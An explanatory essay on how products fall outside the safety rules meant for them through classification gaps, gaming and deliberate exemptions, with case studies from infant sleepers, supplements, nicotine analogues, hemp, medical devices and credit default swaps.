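# How AI systems can fall outside the safety rules meant for them: product classification and its gaps

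## What does it mean for a product to escape its safety rules?

Legislators mostly write safety law class by class, with separate rules for medicines, medical devices, bank deposits, pesticides and cots. A safety regime is a body of rules that requires testing, approval, reporting or other safeguards for one class of product or firm. Classification is the legal decision that a product or firm belongs to that class. A product outside the class doesn't have to meet the rules, even if it is just as dangerous as the products inside. Scholars have studied this problem mainly in finance and tax, but it now matters for general-purpose AI too, since software that can both draft a contract and discuss a rash fits badly into classes that lawmakers defined by single uses.

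A bassinet is a small flat bed for a newborn. The Rock 'n Play Sleeper, which Fisher-Price launched in October 2009, did the same job but held the baby at a thirty-degree slope. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform, describes how the Rock 'n Play escaped the federal safety standard for bassinets. At launch, the standard covered the product but set no limit on the angle. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for consumer goods, proposed a limit of five degrees. Fisher-Price asked the CPSC to accommodate the Rock 'n Play, and the agency responded by excluding inclined sleepers from the standard.

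Inclined sleepers therefore had no mandatory standard, although flat bassinets did. A committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer wrote a voluntary standard for inclined sleepers, which arrived only in 2015 and allowed angles of up to thirty degrees. Parents bought 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays before the recall in April 2019, and more than fifty infants died using them. The Rock 'n Play had fallen into a classification gap, meaning that it posed a risk the safety rules addressed but belonged to none of the product classes those rules covered.

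### Why rules need classes, and what puts a product in one

Lawmakers write safety duties for groups of products that share a hazard. A general order to sell safe products wouldn't tell makers which tests to run before launch, because useful tests depend on the hazard. For example, the slope of a surface matters for a sleeping infant but is irrelevant to a kettle. Inspectors also have too little time to check everything. To define a group, lawmakers need a trigger, which is the fact that decides whether a product belongs to it. Most triggers are of five kinds, and many laws combine them.

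One is claimed use, or what the maker says the product is for. Under the CPSC's *Infant Sleep Products* guidance, a name that includes "bed," "bassinet" or "crib" is enough to make something an infant sleep product, if no other federal sleep standard already covers it. This kind of trigger is cheap to check, because the evidence is printed on the box. It can be cheap to dodge for the same reason. (Drug, device and AI law all lean on a version of it, usually under the name of intended purpose or intended use.)

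A rule can instead depend on function, meaning what the product does or is built to do, whatever its label. American law on baby sleep moved towards this trigger in two steps. The rule that the CPSC (2021) wrote after the Rock 'n Play recall covered products "marketed or intended" for the sleep of infants up to five months old. Congress then passed the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which, as the CPSC stressed when it announced the change, also bans inclined products "designed" for sleep, and raises the age to one year. The ban took effect on November 12, 2022 (CPSC, 2023). A firm that sold a sloping bed as a lounge seat might have argued that the earlier wording didn't cover it, but that argument is much weaker now.

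Composition triggers depend on what a product contains, and food law has some odd ones. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspects most meat products, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most other food. According to AURI's *FDA USDA Jurisdictional Chart*, the USDA regulates pepperoni pizza and the FDA regulates cheese pizza, and a meat sauce moves from the FDA to the USDA at 3% red meat. An open-faced roast beef sandwich is a USDA product, but FSIS, the USDA's inspection service, tells its staff that the same sandwich with a second slice of bread on top falls under the FDA.

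The extra slice changes how often inspectors visit the plant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspection of Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products*, USDA inspectors carry out tasks in processing plants at least once every eight-hour shift. The FDA must visit high-risk food plants once every three years and other plants once every five, and GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since fiscal year 2018.

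Size is simpler to determine because it can be measured by sales, staff, weight or dose. A butcher's shop can sell some meat to hotels and restaurants without routine federal inspection if those sales stay under a yearly dollar limit. FSIS's *Retail Exemptions Adjusted Dollar Limitations* (2025) puts the 2024 limit for meat at $100,900 and adjusts it for changes in prices.

The last kind of trigger is the type of firm. American banks have displayed the words "FDIC-Insured" at their doors for almost a century, as Dan Awrey notes in *Banking, Technology, and Instability*, a March 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The sign means a federal insurer will repay depositors, up to a limit, if the bank fails. That protection, and the supervision that comes with it, depends on the firm being a bank. The operator of a payment app may hold a customer's spending money in much the same way without being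 a bank.

### Three causes of escape

Products end up outside their regimes for different reasons, and it is easy to run them together under the word "loophole."

Sometimes a firm games the classification by changing a product's label or design, or its own corporate structure, mainly to fall outside a class. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms and conditions so that strict European privacy law would cover less of its user data.

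In other cases, a product escapes the rules because nobody foresaw it, as seems to have happened with the Rock 'n Play in 2009. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2005 guidelines did not discuss sloping beds because no company sold one, and the federal standard probably had no angle limit for the same reason. Pollman treats this kind of mismatch between old law and new business models separately from deliberate avoidance. Such gaps can also remain after regulators fix the rules for a related product. Infant support cushions had neither a mandatory nor a voluntary standard until the CPSC (2024) issued a rule for them.

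From 2010 the Rock 'n Play fell outside the rules for a different reason, although the product had not changed since 2009. The CPSC knew about it, knew that it would fail the five-degree limit, and left it out on purpose. This was a chosen exemption, like the butcher's sales limit.

Who is to blame depends on why the product escaped the rules. A firm that games a rule chose to do so. A firm whose product falls into an unforeseen gap may have done nothing wrong in how the product was classified, though it can still be careless about safety, as the committee found Fisher-Price to be. When a regulator chooses to exempt a product, it is responsible for that decision, and anyone who lobbied for the exemption shares some of the responsibility. Fisher-Price's letter to the CPSC wasn't gaming in the strict sense, because the company got the rule changed rather than changing its product, though some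 readers will think that is worse.

The different causes also call for different remedies. A wider definition can close an unforeseen gap, but a firm determined to stay outside the rules may redesign its product around the new wording. Gaming therefore calls for a trigger that is harder to manipulate or a rule against evasion itself. These remedies help little with a deliberate exemption, where somebody has to reopen the original decision and win the argument. It can be hard to tell which cause is at work because firms seldom publish their reasons for a design. Much of what is known about Fisher-Price's reasoning comes from internal documents that congressional investigators obtained.

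### When escape pays

Suppose that complying with a regime would cost a firm C. Escaping costs r, the price of relabelling or redesigning the product. There is also a chance p that a regulator catches the firm and imposes a penalty F. For a firm that cares only about expected money, escape pays when

C > r + pF

Suppose C is $10 million, r is $0.5 million, p is 10% and F is $20 million. Staying outside the rules then costs the firm an expected 0.5 + (0.1 × 20) = $2.5 million, which is $7.5 million less than complying. To remove that gain, the regulator would have to raise p to (10 − 0.5) / 20 = 47.5%, catching nearly half the firms that try, or keep p at 10% and raise the penalty to $95 million.

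This model is crude. A firm that loses its case often has to comply as well as pay, which changes pF to p(F + C) and lowers the break-even chance to about 32%. C should also be reduced by whatever the firm gains from being inside the class, which can be a lot, as when the sign on the bank's door attracts customers.

The relabelling cost r is easy to underrate because it includes lost sales. Fisher-Price tested how the Rock 'n Play would sell as a "Soother" instead of a "Sleeper." The House Committee on Oversight and Reform found that new mothers were more interested in the Sleeper, and the company didn't change its marketing. A claimed-use trigger may therefore be harder to avoid than one would expect when the product sells because of the claim.

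When a product falls into an unforeseen gap or already has an exemption, r and p are both roughly zero. Any compliance cost then gives the firm a reason to stay outside the rules, and it can do so without taking any action.

Much deliberate escape is also lawful, which removes the penalty term and leaves C > r. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer developed a general theory of this case in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, December 2010). He defines regulatory arbitrage as restructuring a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. It is rational whenever the regulatory savings exceed the added costs of structuring the deal more awkwardly. As an early example, Fleischer cites Roman smallholders who sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, until the emperor Valens banned the practice in 368.

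In a modern example, foreign investors in American shares faced a 30% tax on dividends. Some instead signed a total-return swap, a contract under which an investment bank paid them whatever the shares would have paid. Legally, they received no dividend, so the tax did not apply. In return, they paid the bank a fee, accepted the risk that it would default, and gave up the right to vote the shares. That suits a passive investor, but an activist who wants the votes will keep the shares and pay the tax. Fleischer argues more generally that arbitrage needs a substitute that closely matches the asset in cash returns and in whatever else the buyer wants from it.

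The gap can arise because two regimes treat the same transaction differently, because one regime treats two equivalent transactions differently, or because the rules change over time. The bassinet and the inclined sleeper resemble the second case. Fleischer also lists what constrains arbitrage: legal limits, transaction costs, professional norms, personal ethics and politics. Fleischer thinks professional norms and ethics have become almost trivial constraints, an informed impression based partly on conversations with about a dozen New York lawyers. If it is right, large firms with expensive counsel will escape regulation most often, and start-ups and family businesses will bear more of its cost.

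Fleischer calls the technique "perfectly legal." Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects to that description and argues that the parties' intentions should count. The dispute is about blame, but it also affects the expected penalty, which is no longer zero if a court or regulator can consider why a firm chose a structure.

The British economist Charles Goodhart considered the same incentive from the regulator's side. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that effective rules penalise the firms they cover relative to those just outside, so business moves across the line. Stricter rules make this worse because firms differ in how much it costs them to escape. On the figures above, every firm whose cost of escape, r, is below C − pF, or $8 million, gains by leaving. Doubling the cost of compliance raises that cut-off to $18 million. Fewer firms then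 stay under the rule, though it may protect people better against those that do.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, develops the argument in an appendix. Banks had moved business into lightly regulated associates before the crash of 2007, and the report says bluntly that this should not have surprised supervisors. When regulation applies only above a certain size, activity bunches just below the limit. Each fix leads to a new workaround, and the rulebook grows more complex "almost certainly without becoming less porous." The report suggests that if nobody is trying to avoid a rule, the rule may have no effect.

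But it doesn't treat every exit from a rule as a failure. It proposes closer supervision only for hedge funds above a certain size, and predicts that most funds will shrink to avoid it. It describes this as a good outcome, because a small fund can usually fail without taking a market down with it. Shrinking removes the danger the rule was meant to address, while renaming a sloping bed leaves the danger in place. Whether an exit is a failure therefore depends largely on how closely the condition that triggers the rule tracks the risk.

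### The case for leaving products out

A boundary also spares the makers of low-risk products compliance costs that would add little safety. If a product would cause $1 million of harm over its life and compliance costs $10 million, regulating it wastes at least $9 million, and the makers least able to pay may leave the market. In the 2009 report, Goodhart and his coauthors supported regulating the few brokers and hedge funds whose failure would disrupt the financial system, but saw no case for regulating every small one. Fleischer goes further and says that the optimal amount of regulatory arbitrage is not zero, since some rules exist to please an interest group and the public loses nothing when firms avoid them.

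This doesn't justify any particular line. Decades ago, GAO's *Food Safety and Quality* criticised the split between sandwiches with one slice of bread and those with two, and argued that agencies would use their inspectors better if they assigned them by risk. A narrow class makes sense when there is good evidence that the products outside it are safer, or that the rules would do little to make them safer.

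Fisher-Price appealed to the same principle in 2010, warning in a letter that the five-degree limit would catch "products that do not present the risks at which the rule is aimed." That is a good reason for an exemption if it is true, but the company had no research showing that babies could sleep safely on a slope. The CPSC granted the exclusion anyway. Nobody at the agency or in the industry studied the question properly until 2019, when an expert working for the CPSC found the Rock 'n Play and similar products unsafe for infant sleep.

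## How have drugs and medical devices avoided their own regimes?

A company that keeps its product out of the drug class avoids much more regulation than Fisher-Price did when it avoided a limit on the slope of a bed. In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, usually based on clinical trials that take years, while most foods need no approval. Whether a product is a drug or a food depends mainly on its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or an article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body."

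### Words on the label

Vitamins and herbal pills affect the body, and most people take them for that reason. Congress still classified them as food rather than drugs in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, as long as makers limit what they claim about them.

The same calcium tablet can fall under different rules depending on the claim on its label. The FDA's *Structure/Function Claims* uses a statement about calcium and strong bones as its example of a structure/function claim, which describes how an ingredient affects the normal structure or function of the body. The maker doesn't need permission to print this claim, but must have evidence for it, notify the FDA within 30 days of first using it, and add a disclaimer that the agency hasn't evaluated it. A claim that links calcium to a lower risk of osteoporosis is a health claim, which a maker may use only under an FDA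 regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the tablet is labeled as a treatment for osteoporosis, it is a drug.

The FDA wrote a rule in 2000 to separate structure/function claims from disease claims, and its guide to the rule lists criteria for telling them apart. A supplement maker may claim that a product helps "maintain" cholesterol that is already normal, but not that it "lowers" cholesterol. Many shoppers probably read the two claims the same way.

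This exemption is deliberate, and there is a decent case for it. Nobody can patent garlic, so few firms would pay for the trials required of drugs, and mostly harmless products would have gone off the market. But a product doesn't have to be harmless to qualify. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas the FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before it can remove it. In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. It retreated after criticism of its evidence and banned ephedra only in 2004, a year after a professional baseball pitcher who had been taking it died of heatstroke. The exemption remained in place, and in 2019 Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the market had grown from about 4,000 products at the time of the Act to at least 50,000.

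Congress deliberately let supplement makers swap "lowers" for "maintains" in their claims, but it gave no such permission to sellers of "research use only" peptides. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved drugs, such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic. Others have barely been tried in people, such as BPC-157, which athletes inject in the hope of healing injuries. FDA regulations let suppliers ship unapproved substances for laboratory work if the label warns against use in humans. Websites have misused that exemption by selling vials to the public with the warning printed on them.

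This is the plainest case of gaming among the episodes here, and it is weak as a legal argument. The FDA can infer intended use from any relevant evidence, including advertising, so the label isn't decisive. In December 2024 the agency sent warning letters to several sellers of semaglutide and similar compounds, citing text on the sellers' own websites as evidence that they meant the products for people. In the terms of the earlier model, the tactic survives because r is almost nothing, just the cost of printing a line of text, and p is low because a small web shop can close and reopen under another name. Laboratories do buy peptides, and some customers say that they can't afford or obtain the approved versions. But a consumer who injects a research vial has no assurance about its dose or sterility.

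### From tobacco to nicotine to something very like nicotine

Lawmakers can avoid arguments about labels by defining a class by what a product contains, but tobacco law shows how that can go wrong too. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over products "made or derived from tobacco," and in 2016 the agency extended its rules to e-cigarettes. To sell a new e-cigarette, a company has to show the FDA that allowing it would be appropriate for the protection of public health.

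Puff Bar, a brand of flavoured disposable e-cigarettes, had no such authorisation. The FDA sent it a warning letter on July 20, 2020. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2021), the brand told its mailing list on February 19, 2021 that it was back. The new version contained nicotine made without tobacco.

*Synthetic Nicotine* (Sheikh, 2022), a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that synthetic nicotine costs three to four times as much to make as nicotine from tobacco. It was once too expensive to mass-produce, which may be why nobody worried about it in 2009. The gap was there from the start, but it only became worth using when the price fell. By 2021, about 26% of high-school students who vaped named a synthetic-nicotine product as their usual brand.

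Puff Bar's two chief executives denied dodging the law. In CBS News' *How companies like Puff Bar have avoided FDA regulation*, they said that they served adult smokers who wanted to quit cigarettes, that the new formula had fewer toxins, and that they would withdraw their products if a law ordered it. They also pointed out that cigarettes, which kill 480,000 Americans a year, remain on sale. That is a fair point about tobacco law, but it doesn't show that their product was safe. Sheikh found no conclusive research on whether synthetic nicotine is safer than the tobacco kind. The two are the same molecule, though synthetic nicotine can contain more of a mirror-image form that scientists have studied less.

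Robert Jackler, a tobacco researcher at Stanford, told CBS News that the FDA already had the power to act, because if synthetic nicotine products weren't tobacco products, they were unapproved drugs. His argument is a good one, since nicotine affects the functions of the body. But the FDA had some reason for caution, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency couldn't regulate ordinary cigarettes as drugs. The FDA said it would decide case by case, and as of March 2022 it had not tried to regulate the synthetic nicotine market. The gap was therefore due partly to the definition and partly to the FDA's hesitation.

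Congress then widened the definition to cover nicotine "from any source." President Biden signed the change on March 15, 2022, and it took effect on April 14, about fourteen months after Puff Bar's return. The FDA (2022) referred to reports that makers had switched "in an attempt to evade FDA regulation." If those reports are right, the switch was gaming. Congress also had to exempt foods with no more than trace amounts of natural nicotine, such as tomatoes (Federal Register, 2023).

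The 2022 amendment closed the gap for about a year. In 2023 Charlie's Holdings launched Spree Bar, a vape containing 6-methylnicotine. Federal law defines nicotine by its chemical name and formula, C₁₀H₁₄N₂. The new compound has a methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) where nicotine has a single hydrogen, so its formula is C₁₁H₁₆N₂, and on the company's reading it isn't nicotine. *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* reproduces the company's claim that its ingredient doesn't "contain nicotine from any source," the wording used in the 2022 amendment. In the same statement, the company concedes that the ingredient feels like nicotine and may be addictive.

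The compound may be worse than nicotine. In rodents, smaller doses produced larger responses and the lethal dose was lower, according to Scientific American's *Vape Additives that Mimic Nicotine Are Potent—and Largely Unregulated* (2024). These results may not carry over fully to people. Some sellers advertise such analogues as less addictive than nicotine, but at the time nobody had systematically studied how addictive the compound is.

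The pouches that followed were also badly labelled. *Nicotine Analogues in Oral Pouch Products and Associated Marketing Claims* (Ciancio, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 6-methylnicotine in all fifteen pouches tested, which came from five brands. Pouches with a labelled dose contained between 4% and 16.5% of it, and one labelled as 25 mg contained about 1 mg. One brand claimed to use nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, but the tests found none. Three brands described themselves as exempt from FDA rules, but all four pouches from one of them contained traces of real nicotine, so those pouches may be tobacco products.

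Jabba, Caceres and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nicotine Analogue, Nicotine and CBD in US-marketed “Tobacco-Free” Cigarettes*, found the same compound in cigarettes. Each contained roughly 0.5 mg of it, against 7 to 9 mg of nicotine in the Newport cigarettes used for comparison, though the analogue's greater potency may narrow the difference. The filler was probably hemp. A firm can therefore sell a menthol cigarette that contains no tobacco and argue that tobacco law doesn't apply to it.

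Some of the pressure to close this second gap comes from the tobacco industry. KSL's *Nicotine-like chemicals in US vapes may be more potent than nicotine* reported that in May 2024 Altria, which makes Marlboro in the United States, asked the FDA to establish what authority it had over the compounds. Altria had already lost sales to illegal disposable vapes, and a firm that pays for compliance has an interest in making its rivals pay too. Truth Initiative's *What are nicotine analogs* reports that California and Denver have brought analogues under their flavour restrictions and that Indiana has banned their sale. Congress hasn't changed the federal definition, and tobacco law has no equivalent of the controlled-drug rule that covers near copies of banned drugs.

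Meanwhile, the FDA has made it easier to sell products that stay in the regulated class. In May 2026 it said it would tolerate the sale of some unauthorised e-cigarettes and pouches while it reviews them, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The guidance applies to products with nicotine from any source, so it doesn't directly address nicotine analogues. It may still weaken manufacturers' reason for using analogues, since a maker of ordinary nicotine pouches no longer always has to wait for a decision before selling.

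### How a farm definition legalised intoxicating gummies

Hemp and marijuana are the same species. The 2018 Farm Bill separated them by their content of delta-9 THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound. It defined hemp as cannabis, or anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. This test was workable for plants grown for fibre or seed but worked badly for sweets, because the limit is a percentage. A gummy with a dry weight of five grams can contain 15 mg of delta-9 THC and stay within the limit, though many people would find 5 mg intoxicating.

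Chemists also got around the definition by converting CBD, a hemp compound that doesn't intoxicate, into delta-8 THC, which does, because the definition capped only delta-9 THC. Growers sold flower rich in THCA, an acid that turns into THC when the buyer heats it. In 2022 a federal appeals court accepted that delta-8 products from hemp were lawful under the plain words of the Farm Bill, and said that if Congress had created a loophole by mistake, Congress should fix it.

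Kevin Sabet, who heads a group that opposes legal marijuana, calls the gap a drafting error that an industry exploited. That seems about right, although "exploited" covers a range of conduct. Farmers who planted hemp for CBD in 2019 were using the law as Congress intended, but firms that later converted the CBD into delta-8 were gaming the oversight by designing a product to fit the wording of the legal definition of hemp.

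Congress took almost seven years to respond. A new definition of hemp became law in November 2025 as part of a spending bill. Senator Mitch McConnell added it because of the intoxicating products that the Farm Bill had made legal, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Changes to “Hemp” Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole*. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) explains the changes. To address the flower, the 0.3% limit now applies to total THC, including THCA. To address delta-8, the definition excludes products with cannabinoids that the plant can't make, or that it can make but that were synthesised outside it. To address the gummy, it limits a finished product to 0.4 mg of THC and similar compounds per container, regardless of weight.

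The new definition was due to take effect on November 12, 2026, but President Trump signed a delay on September 2 (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant can't produce took effect on November 12. *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) gives December 11 as the date for most of the rest. Delta-8, the product that made the loophole famous, occurs naturally in cannabis in small amounts, so it probably kept its hemp status in early December. The law also required the FDA to publish lists of the relevant cannabinoids within 90 days, but the agency hadn't done so by August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

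Jonathan Miller of the US Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, told Reed that the limits would eliminate 95% of hemp-derived cannabinoid products, more than $30 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs. Those are the industry's own figures. A better objection is that anything that loses hemp status becomes marijuana under federal law, so going from 0.4 mg of THC in a container to 0.5 mg turns an ordinary product into a controlled substance. Some CBD oils with traces of THC will cross that line too. Miller's group says it would accept age limits, manufacturing standards and accurate labels. A Senate bill from November 2026 would set a minimum age of 21 and require outside testing, while raising the THC limit to 1%. Fourteen Republican senators, whose priority is getting "candy-flavored drugs" out of gas stations, urged Trump to oppose any further delay. The old definition left intoxicating products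 with few federal safeguards and the new one prohibits most of them, while the Senate bill would create a class in between.

### Devices that resemble older devices

Device makers have usually had less need to leave their regime, because it contains an easier route. Since 1976 American law has sorted devices by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and class III covers those that support life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective. Most class II devices take the easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the Act. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any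 difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average premarket approval and about 20 on an average 510(k) review. The shorter review makes sense for most products because engineers improve devices in small steps, and a new trial for every change to a surgical screw would delay improvements and produce little new knowledge.

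But small differences can add up, because a maker may choose a predicate that itself reached the market by resembling an earlier device. If each generation differs slightly from the last, the tenth can differ a great deal from the first, even though every comparison was reasonable. If nobody tested the first device properly, a finding of equivalence is little evidence that the tenth is safe.

Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup, combined this weakness with an old exemption. When Congress created the classes in 1976, it let high-risk device types already on the market keep using 510(k) until the FDA called for full applications. These hips belonged to that group. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling one called the ASR XL in the United States in 2005 without running a clinical trial of it. In some patients, the surfaces wore against each other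 and released cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR devices worldwide.

DePuy sold its hip through a route that Congress had deliberately left open as a temporary measure and that the FDA had been slow to close, without disguising the hip as something else. In 1990 Congress told the agency to deal with the remaining devices of this kind, either by moving them to a lower class or by demanding full applications. The FDA issued its final order for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, forty years after the original exemption and more than five years after the recall. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended that the FDA replace 510(k)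 for moderate-risk devices because a test of similarity can't establish safety, but the agency kept it.

### When a product fits two regimes

Sometimes a product fits the definitions of both a drug and a device, and the dispute is over which regime should apply. Barium sulphate is a chalky liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray so that the gut shows up on the image. It fits the definition of a drug because doctors use it for diagnosis. It also fits the definition of a device, which covers diagnostic articles that don't achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, because it works by blocking the X-rays.

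The FDA argued that it could regulate a product as either a drug or a device if the product met both definitions, and it chose to treat barium as a drug. Genus Medical Technologies, which sold a barium product, preferred the lighter and cheaper device regime and sued. In *Genus v. FDA* (April 2021), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the company. Almost every device also meets the broad definition of a drug, so the FDA's view would have let it put nearly any device through drug approval, and the separate device regime would have meant little.

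It is hard to call this gaming, since Genus hadn't changed its product or hidden what it did, and doctors had used barium for decades. But the ruling affected far more than one company, because the FDA had to reconsider other products it regulated as drugs. Twenty months later, in December 2022, Congress declared that contrast agents and some other products are drugs and not devices, whatever the general definitions imply. Naming the products settled the matter quickly, but the definitions still overlap for anything that isn't on the list. The EU has a rule of doubt that sends such borderline products to the medicines regime, and American law has separate rules for products that combine a drug with a device.

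Laboratory-developed tests also raise the question of whether something is a product at all. A single laboratory designs and runs each of these tests, often on samples that doctors send in. If a manufacturer sells a test kit for the same disease, the kit is a device. For decades the FDA maintained that the laboratories' own tests were devices too, but chose not to enforce most device rules against them. A separate law covers the laboratories' staff and quality control, but it doesn't require anyone outside the laboratory to check, before patients rely on a test, that its results mean what the laboratory claims.

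Theranos, the blood-testing start-up, used this exemption to sell tests to patients, and in 2016 it had to void two years of results from its own machines. Most laboratories are nothing like Theranos, and they have a strong argument for the exemption because hospitals build tests for rare diseases that no manufacturer would find profitable. Stricter classification also delayed urgently needed tests in February 2020, when the government's own coronavirus test kits proved faulty. Laboratories that could have offered alternatives had to wait for emergency authorisation until the FDA relaxed its policy at the end of the month.

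In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out the exemption over four years. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that a laboratory test is a professional service, not an article covered by device law, and that Congress had given oversight of laboratories to a different agency. The FDA restored its earlier regulation that September. The agency had believed that the exemption was its own choice and that it could end it at any time, but under the ruling only Congress can bring the tests into the device regime. A bill to do so failed in 2022.

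### Blood pressure as a matter of lifestyle

Whoop sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025 it added a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day. Under a 2016 law, software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, and Whoop treated its feature as this kind of wellness software. The FDA disagreed, and told the company in a July 2025 warning letter that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a disclaimer didn't change this.

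Whoop kept the feature and argued that blood pressure can inform decisions about sleep and training just as heart rate does. People with no diagnosis have reasons to track their blood pressure, and a wristband may prompt some of them to see a doctor sooner. But a wearer with dangerously high blood pressure who sees a falsely reassuring estimate every morning may not get a proper test.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance and, on the same day, its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA now accepts that a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure and remain a wellness product if its maker offers the figure only for wellness and doesn't claim that it diagnoses or manages a disease. The maker also must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device, and should have validated any clinical-style values it displays. The change came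 less than six months after the warning letter and needed neither an Act of Congress nor a formal rule.

Whether Whoop was exploiting the line between wellness products and medical devices in 2025 depends on whose reading of the 2016 law was right, which no court decided. Since January 2026, the gap has been a deliberate exemption that again depends on what a company says its product is for. A company that sells a wristband for managing hypertension still needs the FDA's permission, even if a wellness band uses the same sensor and shows the same blood pressure readings.

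## How have financial products been kept outside financial regulation?

When a financial product escapes the rules meant for it, the losses can reach people who never bought it, unlike a wristband that misreads blood pressure, which mainly harms its wearer. The losses spread because banks and insurers owe one another so much money. Credit default swaps, the best-known case, escaped insurance, securities, futures and gambling law in 2000. Eight years later they helped bring down AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers.

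### Insurance that wasn't insurance

A credit default swap pays out if a borrower gets into serious financial trouble. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and pays a seller 1% a year, or $100,000, for protection. If the company goes bankrupt and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund the $6 million it lost. If the company survives, the seller keeps the fees and pays nothing.

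This looks much like fire insurance for a bond, and an insurer that sold it would have had to hold reserves against future claims. But the buyer of a swap doesn't have to own the bond, so a hedge fund with no stake in the company can buy the same contract and collect the same $6 million. New York's insurance superintendent told Congress in *Hearing to Review the Role of Credit Derivatives in the U.S. Economy* (Dinallo, 2008) that he regarded a "covered" swap, whose buyer owns the bond, as insurance, and a "naked" swap as a bet.

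In 2000, under an earlier superintendent, someone asked the same department whether a swap was insurance if the payment was "not dependent upon the buyer having suffered a loss." The department said no. Dinallo thought the question had been carefully worded to cover only naked swaps, and complained that the market treated the answer as a ruling on all swaps.

The market's reading had some basis, though. *CDS Are Not Insurance Contracts* (2012), a blog post that reproduces the opinion, interprets it to mean that a swap stays outside insurance law as long as the contract doesn't require the buyer to prove a loss. On that reading, insurance law applies only if the contract includes that requirement, which a lawyer can easily leave out even when the buyer owns the bond.

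The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000, removed the other obstacles. It excluded these swaps from regulation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives. It left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares and bonds, with little more power over them than to pursue fraud. It also overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops," businesses that took bets on share prices without buying any shares. New York had made running a bucket shop a felony in 1909, and Dinallo thought that law prohibited naked swaps.

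This exemption was deliberate. In November 1999, a group that included the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC had recommended excluding most privately negotiated derivatives. The group argued that the banks and large firms trading them could protect themselves, and that legal uncertainty would push the business abroad. Under the exemption, sellers didn't have to report what they sold, so the size of the market was uncertain. Estimates for swaps ran as high as $62 trillion, nearly four times the $16 trillion of American private debt that Dinallo counted.

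### What AIG did with the exemption

AIG sold its swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. The subsidiary wasn't an insurance company, so state insurance regulators didn't supervise it. Its customers relied on a guarantee from AIG, which had a top credit rating. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, the swap business grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007.

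No rule required AIG to set aside reserves for these contracts, but many of them required it to hand over collateral if the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. The securities lost value, and rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008. Buyers demanded cash at once, and AIG couldn't sell assets fast enough to pay them. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion the next day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put AIG's swap exposure to mortgage-related securities at $79 billion and the government's eventual commitment at more than $180 billion. The government later recovered the money with a profit of roughly $23 billion.

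AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), because AIG owned a small savings bank and the OTS oversaw any company that owned one and wasn't already under the Federal Reserve. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010 (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010), while the whole group had about $1 trillion before the crash. An agency with expertise in home loans was therefore responsible for a global derivatives dealer. The crisis commission listed AIG's success in "selecting a weak U.S. regulator" and its decision to put its derivatives unit in London among the reasons the company failed (Insurance Journal, 2011).

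The Office of Thrift Supervision replied that Financial Products had been in business long before the agency took over supervision in 2000. That is a good argument that AIG didn't design the unit around the agency, but most of the growth in swaps came after 2000. Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* quotes a 2009 hearing in which the agency's acting director accepted some responsibility. AIG's motive is harder to establish, since a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for owning a savings bank.

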